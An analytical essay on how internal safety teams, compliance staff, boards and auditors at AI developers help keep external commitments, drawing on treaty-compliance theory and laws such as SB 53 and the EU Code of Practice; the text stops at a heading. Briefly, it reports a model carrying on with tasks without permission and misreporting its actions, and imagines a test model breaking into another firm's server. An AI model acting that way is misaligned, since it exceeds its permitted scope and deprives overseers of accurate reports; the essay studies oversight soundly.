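# Internal compliance actors at AI developers as channels for external governance commitments

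## Who inside an AI company carries its outside commitments?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have promised governments, regulators and the public that they will test those models for dangerous abilities and hold back any they cannot make safe. Legislators have since turned some of these promises into law. Much of the work of keeping the promises falls to the companies' own employees and board members.

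Two events at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, show how uneven the position of such people can be. On 28 September 2026 the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Within about a week it dismissed three safety researchers. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company accused them of mishandling information, while the researchers said they were dismissed because they had been outspoken and had been in contact with outside evaluators.

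These events raise the question of when and how people inside a company can hold it to its promises to outsiders. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but objected that a private company with strong financial reasons to have the best product on the market should not be the one deciding. The objection is serious, but as long as the company does decide, outsiders depend on people inside it who can make their interests count in the decision.

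### How far a commitment binds

An external commitment is a duty a company owes to outsiders under a public pledge, an agreement with an authority, or a law. These forms differ mostly in what happens when the company fails to meet the commitment.

A public pledge is the least binding kind of commitment. At the end of September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. A signatory that ignores it risks its reputation and the government's goodwill, but probably little else. An agreement with an authority is harder to abandon. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI accepted conditions in return for the state not opposing its corporate restructuring. Neither side can end that agreement alone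 or prevent a dispute over it from going to court. A statute is the most binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety plan, and violations can bring penalties of millions of dollars (Fortune, 2026).

These categories overlap because SB 53 lets the developer decide much of what goes in the plan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires little more than that a company choose its own voluntary plan, describe it honestly and not violate it. A pledge can therefore become a legal duty once the company includes it in the plan.

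OpenAI sets out its own approach to severe risks in an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, and wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of California and the European Union. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. The group notes, for example, that OpenAI commits in the Preparedness Framework to work with third parties on evaluations, but says in the newer document only that it "may" seek their input. Breaking the newer document's commitments exposes OpenAI to penalties under SB 53, so an employee who wants to invoke a promise needs to know which document contains it.

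### Frameworks, tests and release decisions

Both OpenAI documents are safety frameworks, the policies developers publish on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models, but only nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development. Most of the policies are based on capability thresholds. A common threshold is the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a known biological weapon.

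Staff run capability tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. They give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and compare its performance with a level they fixed beforehand. A low score can help rule the ability out, but because a high score does not prove that the model has it, OpenAI also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour, before reaching what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better techniques may reveal more ability later.

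OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records one such judgment. After several rounds of evaluation, the company concluded that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, could find previously unknown security holes in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without human direction. Astra became the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

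Staff test what a model can do, and they also run alignment tests to see what it tends to do. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on the alignment tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes it carrying on with tasks without asking permission and misreporting its own actions.

All of this informs the release decision, in which the company chooses whether to make a model available outside its walls, to whom and with what safeguards. If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI's newer framework requires the company to add safeguards that reduce the risk before deploying it. A company also decides when its own staff can use a model, which is often long before the public can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

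### Four kinds of insider

An internal compliance actor is anyone inside an AI company whose job includes making it keep its external commitments. This covers many people without "compliance" in their title. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers dismissed, did cross-company work on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. Outside evaluators do not count as internal actors here, even when a company opens its records to them.

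Developers treat these people as evidence of good faith. When OpenAI (2025) described its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, it cited its Safety Advisory Group and a board committee that can delay releases. How much this should reassure outsiders depends a good deal on whom such people answer to, who can dismiss them and what they can see.

Safety teams design and run the tests, so they usually have the closest view of a model's behaviour, but they are also the most exposed to management decisions. OpenAI's safety department has reported to a vice president of research and safety since July 2026, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, defended the arrangement by saying that safety engineers would have a say much earlier in model design and launch decisions. His argument is reasonable, but the arrangement also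 places the testers under an executive who is responsible for research on the models they test. Management can also dismiss individual members or abolish a whole team. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups.

A safety advisory group is a committee of staff that reviews test results and recommends safeguards to the company's leaders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, those leaders may approve or reject the group's recommendations. The group's members come from several departments and remain employees who can be dismissed like any others. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group's leadership rotated on one-year terms, which a spokesperson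 presented as a way to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. A short term may also leave a chair little time to build the authority to challenge more senior colleagues.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives much of this responsibility to a single employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer and the chief executive share the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may do based on it.

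**Directors and trustees.** Directors have no manager. They owe duties of loyalty and care that courts can enforce, and the body that appoints them can often remove them. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, only the nonprofit's board appoints the for-profit company's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's board also has a safety committee that oversees safety decisions. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board but may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information its members regularly get, as well as anything else they receive on AI safety and security.

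That is wide access for an outsider, but it covers only what other people have chosen to put before a board. The committee's members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any dedicated staff to help it oversee the company. Directors without their own staff will depend mostly on what employees tell them.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust oversees the company alongside the board. The trust receives regular briefings and can ask for an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers its models pose. The trustees do not report to the chief executive, but they often learn of decisions only after others have made them. Anthropic normally sends Risk Reports to the board and the trust only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved them.

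**Compliance and legal staff** work out which duties apply, what the deadlines are and whether an event counts as a breach. At OpenAI, the legal department determines which updates the Frontier Governance Framework needs, and the chief compliance officer and general counsel are among those who may propose changes. The board safety committee and the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary responsible for compliance with the European code, then oversee material changes. Lawyers may also take part when the company first makes a commitment. For example, a deputy general counsel signed the California memorandum on OpenAI's behalf.

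In companies generally, compliance staff report to a general counsel or chief compliance officer, who reports to the chief executive and sometimes also to the board. The people they report to can normally dismiss them. Compliance staff see contracts, incident files and letters from regulators, but they rely on technical colleagues to tell them what a model did. This matters when, for example, a company must decide after an incident whether it has to notify the authorities.

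**Internal auditors.** An internal audit unit tests whether a company's controls work, independently of the people it checks, and reports to the board. In long-regulated industries, its head commonly answers to the board's audit committee, which has a say in any dismissal, and its staff can demand the records they need. AI developers have published much less about this role than about the others. OpenAI agreed with the California Attorney General to set up an Audit & Risk Committee made up only of independent directors, which would naturally receive an auditor's findings. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy. It also commissions a roughly annual third-party review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were sound.

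Each signatory of the White House accord is supposed to have an in-house team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Whether the in-house team amounts to internal audit will depend on whom it reports to. If it reports to the executives whose decisions it examines, it is closer to a second safety team.

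### Interpreting, warning and blocking

An insider can help a company keep a commitment by interpreting it, warning of a breach, or blocking a decision. Each requires different powers, and a person may well have one without the others.

Interpreting a commitment means deciding what it requires in a particular case. OpenAI's board safety committee, for example, has a right of approval over company actions relating to "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain points out that the company has never publicly explained what those words cover, so someone inside has to decide. The same problem arose when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune, the group argued in part that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Whoever interprets an ambiguous rule just before a launch makes much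 of the release decision, possibly without anyone else noticing.

Giving warning means telling someone able to act that the company is breaking a commitment or is about to. It takes knowledge and some courage, but not seniority. A worker who warns someone, inside or outside the company, is a whistleblower. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. It also shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, so more people might spot a problem. But a warning does not oblige anyone to act. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the three former researchers addressed their open letter to OpenAI's board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. It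 was up to those recipients to decide what to do about it.

Few insiders can block a decision by withholding a required approval. OpenAI's board safety committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, but leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide together. The board and the trust must also approve when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose unavoidable risks anyway.

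A question from an internal overseer can work much like a veto. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board safety committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held a model back on many other occasions. The effect presumably depends on everyone knowing that the committee could block a release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer holds all of these roles. The officer interprets the policy, receives reports of noncompliance and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. This probably makes rulings quick and consistent, but an officer who reads the policy loosely will also see fewer breaches to act on and fewer reasons to refuse approval. Anthropic requires that a report about the officer's own conduct reach at least one board member, which is a sensible precaution against misconduct.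 It offers less protection against an honest but overly generous reading of the policy, because staff who accept that reading would have nothing to report.

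## Why would an outside commitment need people inside the company?

Political scientists have long asked why governments keep treaties when no higher authority can make them. AI developers' commitments are often similarly hard to enforce, because the outsiders who receive them cannot easily detect or punish a breach. Several theories explain treaty compliance by what happens inside the state, among its officials, lawyers and voters. Applied to a company, these theories imply quite different roles for insiders.

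### Groups that gain from compliance

In 1985, twenty-one European countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, a cause of acid rain, by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Each country would pay for its own cuts, but much of the benefit would go to other countries because the wind carried pollution across borders. Each therefore had a reason to leave the work to others. The treaty's monitoring programme measured only total pollution and relied on governments to report their own reductions. Most still reported meeting the target on time, according to the *Introduction* to Xinyuan Dai's *International Institutions and National Policies*.

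Pressure from other states does not obviously explain why states comply with treaties. *Compliance mechanisms* (Dai, 2007) observes that even when a treaty body publishes information about compliance, states often do not use it to reward or punish one another. Dai's explanation for compliance is that governments answer to groups at home, and *Why Comply?* (Dai, 2005) sets this out as a game-theoretic model.

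In outline, a government decides how far to comply with an agreement, knowing that some groups at home will gain from compliance and others will lose. Each group judges the government by what it can observe and gives or withholds its support at the next election. Anticipating this, the government chooses the level of compliance most likely to keep it in office. How much a group counts depends on its electoral leverage (how badly the government needs its votes) and its informational status (how well it can tell what the government did). As a rough simplification, the two factors multiply, so a group has little influence if it is large but cannot see a breach, or if it is well informed but has no votes.

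The same mechanism can work against an agreement. In a working paper discussed on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013), Stephen Chaudoin points out that people who stand to lose from compliance will mobilise too. So elections make a government more responsive, but they make it more compliant only if supporters of compliance have the votes and the information.

In an AI company, the chief executive and anyone who shares the final say on releases play the government's role. The public has the most to gain from compliance but is outside the company. Inside, supporters are likely to include safety staff, lawyers who would have to defend a breach, and directors with a duty to the company's mission. Product teams and investors often stand to lose from a delay. So do employees who own shares, who may include the safety researchers, so supporters and opponents overlap more than they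 usually would in a dispute over acid rain.

Insiders who favour compliance usually have good information. Their leverage is much less certain, since nobody in the company holds an election.

### Who can see a breach?

Outsiders have very little information about what happens inside a company. Dai (2002) argues in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* that the victims of a treaty violation can detect it with little effort, provided that they feel the effect and can tell who caused it. For example, an exporter soon notices when a foreign government closes its market, but nobody directly notices when a country produces too many ozone-destroying chemicals.

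Dai expects states to pay for central inspection, as they do for nuclear non-proliferation, when victims cannot see a breach but their governments want to protect them. When victims cannot see a breach and their governments have little interest in protecting them, campaign groups have to detect it.

Breaches of AI safety commitments mostly resemble the ozone case. If a developer skips a test or weakens a safeguard, the public may notice nothing until someone misuses the model, and even then may be unable to trace the harm to the breach. Employees learn of the breach through their ordinary work. This makes them low-effort monitors in Dai's sense, although they are not the main victims and so have less personal reason to speak up.

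Dai adds two cautions that apply to insiders. The first is that people who can collect information may not be able to use it to change behaviour. The second is that whoever exposes a violation often bears the whole burden, while everyone shares the benefit. A person who speaks out against human rights abuses may attract more abuse. An employee who reports a skipped test risks their job for millions of strangers and for colleagues who kept quiet. But Dai notes that monitoring can succeed without everyone taking part, because a few complainants may be enough to engage a government. In a company, a single well-documented report might be enough if it reaches someone with the power to act.

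### Confusion or temptation?

Scholars of treaties have disagreed about why states breach their commitments. The same question applies to companies, and the answer affects what kind of staff a company needs.

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom set out to violate a treaty. They assume that states tend to comply, which they admit nobody can prove, but they give reasons to find it plausible. Governments cannot recalculate costs and benefits every day, so their bureaucracies follow the established rule. Opponents of a treaty inside the bureaucracy usually argue about what it means, because anyone who proposes breaking it outright has a lot of persuading to do. Officials who negotiated an agreement may also take its failure personally. Chayes and Chayes cite the early years of GATT, the world trade agreement, when many of those attending its meetings had drafted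 the rules and would have found violations embarrassing.

On this account, most apparent breaches come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half had fully met a duty to report their annual consumption. An expert group found that most of the rest were developing countries, which generally could not report without technical help. Chayes and Chayes's approach is known as the managerial view because it relies on clarification, assistance and discussion, with little role for punishment.

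A company that accepts this view should hire people who can interpret rules and build things. For example, it might promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and then fail because no one has built an adequate test or because two teams disagree about whether an update counts as a new model. A capable compliance lawyer and a few more evaluation engineers would solve much of the problem without threats.

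Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt this shows that enforcement is unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts the mistakes at school orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. She finds equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and may prefer ones that require little of them.

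The school board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues propose the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. They illustrate why depth matters with a model of two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%. As the agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the punishment has to grow too. It must at least cancel what the cheater gains, though it need not match the harm done to the other side.

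Downs and colleagues also describe violations that appear deliberate. Under the naval treaty that the major powers negotiated in Washington after the First World War, Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced, and American and Italian ships also exceeded their declared or permitted sizes. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to some that it knew of or suspected. They conclude that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

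The enforcement view also has trouble explaining several arms treaties from the late Cold War and just after it, which required deep cuts without providing for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system may make those cuts look deeper than they were, but they concede that there is no easy answer. Another difficulty is that no one can directly observe how tempted a state was to cheat.

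For AI companies, the managerial view is probably right about many routine duties, such as publishing a document or reporting an incident on time. The enforcement view seems more persuasive for the decisions that matter most. Holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one is deep cooperation in Downs and colleagues' sense, and a good record on easier promises is poor evidence that a company will do it. An insider who can only clarify and assist will be of limited use when executives understand the commitment but would rather not keep it.

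### When does detection deter?

The enforcement argument reduces to a simple inequality. Let *p* be the probability that outsiders detect a breach and *L* the loss they would then impose. Let *C* be the costs that the breach causes inside the company whether or not outsiders find out, such as resignations, and *G* the gain from the breach. A company that weighs only these things keeps its promise when

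*p × L + C > G*

The numbers below are invented and the units are arbitrary. They show what different kinds of insider could contribute.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *C* | *G* | *p × L + C* | Promise kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders rarely find breaches | 5% | 400 | 0 | 50 | 20 | No |
| Insiders make detection more likely | 15% | 400 | 0 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| Key staff would resign | 5% | 400 | 35 | 50 | 55 | Yes |
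| Staff find a cheaper way to comply | 5% | 400 | 0 | 15 | 20 | Yes |
| Outsiders hardly react | 15% | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0.15 | No |
| Detection is certain, but outsiders hardly react | 100% | 1 | 0 | 50 | 1 | No |

If a company gains 50 by breaching a commitment and loses 400 if caught, it breaks even when the chance of detection is 12.5%. An employee who raises that chance from 5% to 15% therefore changes the decision without any formal power. If the loss falls to 1, the same employee makes no difference, because the company would come out 49 ahead even if outsiders learned of every breach on the day it happened. Insiders would then have to create nearly all of the deterrent themselves, through resignations or refusals to work on the release, or make compliance much less burdensome.

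Chayes and Chayes reply, in work that Downs and colleagues quote, that a high chance of discovery can deter a state whether or not sanctions follow, because discovery reduces what the state can expect to gain. That is true when the gain depends on secrecy, as it does for a government that hopes to build missiles before its rival notices. It is less true of a premature release, because the company may keep most of the customers it won even after everyone learns that it cut its testing short.

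The inequality doesn't account for who bears the penalty. The company pays the fine, perhaps years later, when the executive who approved the release may already have been promoted for it. Insiders can reduce this mismatch a little by putting a warning in writing. An executive who ignored a clear memo will find it harder to tell a court or a board that nobody knew, which makes going ahead personally riskier.

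### How outside rules become routine

Companies do not make this kind of calculation for every decision, and some theorists think compliance depends largely on making it unnecessary. In *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997), the legal scholar Harold Koh describes a process of interaction, interpretation and internalisation. Someone challenges a state's conduct, the parties argue over what the rule means in that case, and the state incorporates the resulting interpretation into its own law and procedures. After enough repetitions, officials follow the rule because it has become part of how they work.

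An outside commitment might begin with a regulator asking whether a fine-tuned model needs new testing. A lawyer writes an answer, an engineer adds a step to the release checklist, and a year later a product manager completes that step without knowing that a regulator had asked. Breaking the commitment now means overriding the company's own process, which takes time and draws attention. Someone inside the company has to carry out each of these stages.

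The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it can be thin. Supporters of investment treaties similarly claimed that governments would build treaty obligations into their decision-making for fear of lawsuits. Calamita and Berman (2022), in *The Internalisation of Investment Treaties and the Rule of Law Promise*, observe that no empirical research had ever supported such arguments. Management can also weaken or drop a checklist if it chooses to.

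Koh focuses mainly on how a rule gets into an organisation, while *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017), by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, focuses more on the people between the rule-maker and its target. The paper adds these regulatory intermediaries to the usual two-party model. They may interpret rules, supply expertise or monitor behaviour for a rule-maker that cannot easily do these things itself. An outside auditor is a familiar example. A safety researcher or compliance officer inside the company can do the same work with far better access, but also belongs to the company being regulated.

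That double position creates an obvious risk of capture, in which an intermediary comes to serve the party it should be checking. The company already has influence over the officer because it pays their salary. A regulator that wants to rely on such a person needs safeguards of its own, such as a right to question the officer directly or a rule against dismissing one for an honest report.

In *The Open Corporation* (2002), the legal scholar Christine Parker argues that regulators should regulate a company's self-regulation. They should require the company to have a process for finding and correcting its own failures, and then examine how well it works. Compliance professionals are important to her account because they can bring outside values into management decisions if they have enough standing for managers to listen. Besides confirming that an AI developer had a safety committee, a regulator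 following Parker would ask for a case in which the committee objected and find out what the managers did next.

### Whose reading of the rule?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman gave the strongest reason to distrust internal compliance staff as a channel for outside commitments. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but only loosely defined what employers had to do. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), she argued that employers created visible signs of compliance, such as equal opportunity offices and written policies. The people who staffed these offices then helped to define what compliance meant, and tended to do so in ways that suited management.

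In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger traced how personnel specialists promoted internal grievance procedures as a protection against lawsuits before the courts had clearly accepted them as one. Judges later gave such procedures weight, so the employers' own idea of compliance became part of the law. The danger, even when everyone involved is honest, is symbolic compliance, in which a company has the offices and documents that a rule calls for but makes decisions as it did before.

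Chayes and Chayes describe a case that shows how this can happen even with careful staff. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop a missile defence system in space, while Congress insisted that tests respect the traditional reading of a treaty that forbade testing the system's "components". The Defense Department set up a special legal unit, nominally independent of the missile programme, to review every proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but it usually approved a test because the device lacked the power to work as a real component, or had some other design limit that outsiders might not be able to observe.

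The rules were secret, however, and no Soviet lawyer had seen them. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted the same explanation for Soviet tests. The unit probably did constrain the programme, but it applied an interpretation of the treaty that the Soviet Union had no chance to dispute.

AI developers have more room to interpret rules in their own favor than the employers Edelman studied had. The civil rights law those employers interpreted was vague, but Congress wrote it. Developers write much of their own plans under SB 53, so a convenient interpretation can become part of the rule before anyone has to apply it.

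Defenders of in-house professionals can reply that somebody has to interpret an ambiguous rule. If the company has no compliance staff, the job will fall to managers with a launch date to meet, who are unlikely to read the rule more strictly than compliance staff would. Edelman herself, in *Working Law* (2016), distinguished structures that are merely symbolic from symbolic structures that also have substance. An office created for appearances may attract people who take its purpose seriously, though statistical tests are needed to show how often that happens.

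The process Edelman describes depends partly on courts and regulators accepting an office or a procedure as proof of compliance, and they can refuse to. If an authority reads the internal interpretations and checks some of the decisions made under them, in-house lawyers have a reason to choose interpretations they could defend to an outsider. Edelman's argument is therefore a good reason to supervise insiders, but a much weaker reason to do without them.

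### Where the comparison with states fails

Dai's model assumes that the people who want compliance can help remove a leader who disappoints them, but employees usually cannot. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2020), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, distinguish the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing a leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. When the winning coalition is small, they argue, leaders tend to favour private benefits for its members over policies that are good for everyone. Most employees are outside the selectorate, and a chief executive's winning coalition may be no more than a majority of the board, together with any investors the board cannot risk offending.

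These differences matter even among democracies. Rickard's *Democratic Differences* attributes some of the variation in how well democracies comply with trade agreements to differences in how their electoral systems make politicians compete. A company differs from any of those systems much more than they differ from one another.

Executives can also change who their constituents are. A democratic government that annoys environmentalists still has to face them at the next election, whereas OpenAI was able to dismiss three safety researchers and dissolve its Preparedness team. Hiring can change the constituency too, though more slowly, if a company comes to prefer applicants who are comfortable with its pace.

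Employees have some other kinds of leverage, mostly because they are hard to replace. In November 2023, the great majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. But the staff used their leverage to support Altman against the directors who were supposed to oversee him. Employees who can do a company serious harm will not necessarily use that power when it breaks a promise to outsiders, particularly if they own shares in it.

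In one respect, though, a company is easier to hold to its word than a state. Chayes and Chayes point out that international courts generally cannot compel a state to submit a dispute over a treaty's meaning. A company is subject to a government that can demand documents, impose fines and forbid retaliation against witnesses. A safety researcher has no vote on whether the chief executive stays, but may be able to report a breach to an official who can open an investigation.

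## What do laws and pledges require inside the company?

Governments can strengthen insiders by requiring a company to create certain jobs, protect the people in them and send reports to an authority. Since 2023, AI developers have signed several public pledges and come under new laws in the European Union and California. A New York law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Few of these texts combine detailed requirements for a company's internal organisation with a penalty for ignoring them. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for a checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it. California's SB 53 provides for fines but lets each company choose its own internal arrangements. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to doing both, since it sets out who should be responsible for what and is backed by a law.

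### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and publish reports on what the models could and could not do.

The commitments contained very little about who would do this work. In a passage mostly about research, the companies promised in general terms to empower their "trust and safety teams". Each company also made a more specific promise to run a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy the model.

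Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Inside the company, they agreed to develop accountability arrangements and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" for keeping the other commitments.

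That improved on the 2023 text because a signatory now had to make somebody responsible, but it could still comply by adding the duty to a busy research manager's job. The text did not require that person to be independent of the people building the model, and no outside body could demand to know who held the role.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set of commitments through China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams or equivalent structures, test their models for serious threats, and be more open about what the models can do.

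Little is publicly known about the staff who carry out these promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index describes two layers of safety staff at Alibaba Cloud, a team for its Qwen models and a security team for the wider company. It found no clear governance structure at Z.ai and recommended that DeepSeek publish one. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu, but had not published a safety framework by mid-2026.

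These companies may well have more safety staff than outsiders can see. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run online services to designate people responsible for security, and developers must register many public-facing models with the authorities, which also takes staff. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the same people could delay a model because, for example, it could help someone make a biological weapon.

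### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly risks of large-scale harm. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in another way.

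The Code divides the work inside a company into four responsibilities:

- **Ownership.** Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own activities create.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with that work and checks it. This person may not also run research or product development.
- **Oversight.** A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body, supervises the process.
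- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit, or someone in a similar position, tells the board whether the process is adequate.

A company that follows this scheme counts as having met the requirement. It can choose another arrangement, but would then have to persuade the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, that it suits the company's structure. Smaller companies have lighter duties.

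OpenAI placed its safety department under a vice president of research and safety. Under the Code, an executive in charge of research can own the risks of that research but cannot also monitor them. OpenAI can comply by giving the monitoring to someone else. If nobody else has the job, the company would need a good explanation of why its own arrangement works just as well.

The Code also requires a company's governing bodies to oversee the resources that these people receive, including staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because a testing team that has to compete with a product launch for it may not finish its tests. The Code requires resources to be "appropriate" to the risk but sets no minimum, so a safety team that considers itself understaffed can argue for more staff to the board but can't cite a required number.

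The Code treats independence similarly. It lists signs of a healthy "risk culture", such as staff being able to challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which employees report feeling comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who take information to the authorities. These are examples, and the Code does not require a company to show all of them.

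**Reports to the AI Office.** A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report setting out its risk assessment and safeguards by the time it puts a model on the market. The company may remove material from the report only if national security law requires it. If no independent evaluator helped test the model, the company must justify that. The company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has already received an interim version.

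The company must update the report when it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must give the AI Office access to the update within five business days of approving it. A slow approver could therefore delay bad news, although the Code also requires the company to complete the update within a reasonable time.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Each period begins when the company learns that its model was involved.

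If an engineer notices that a test model has broken into another firm's server, they may treat it as a bug, fix it and move on. Unless someone tells the compliance staff, the people who know about the five-day reporting limit won't hear about the break-in. The company can easily miss the deadline without anyone trying to hide the incident, so compliance depends on ordinary employees recognising an incident and knowing whom to tell.

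### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that the Legislature intends to create more transparency, and that collective safety will also depend partly on developers taking due care. Accordingly, the law requires large developers to disclose a good deal but specifies much less about how they should organise themselves.

SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a framework describing their thresholds and safeguards, and the internal governance practices they use to make sure they follow them. The law does not specify those practices, and it does not require a designated officer, a dedicated budget or an internal auditor.

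California law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including for materially false statements about compliance. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

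In California, an insider's legal authority therefore depends on what the company chose to write in its framework. If the framework says a named officer must approve every release, an executive who ignores the officer may be breaking state law. If it says only that leadership will "consider" the officer's advice, the executive can do so and still proceed with the release. A company worried about penalties has some reason to prefer the second wording. Its safety officer could end up with less authority on paper than before the law, because the company's lawyers wanted to avoid promising too much.

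The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, which leaves such appointments to the company. New York kept a shorter general deadline than SB 53 for reporting incidents, at 72 hours, and higher penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also provided for an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office with its own staff could give a compliance officer someone to call who already knows the company.

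### The White House accord and the Paris Call

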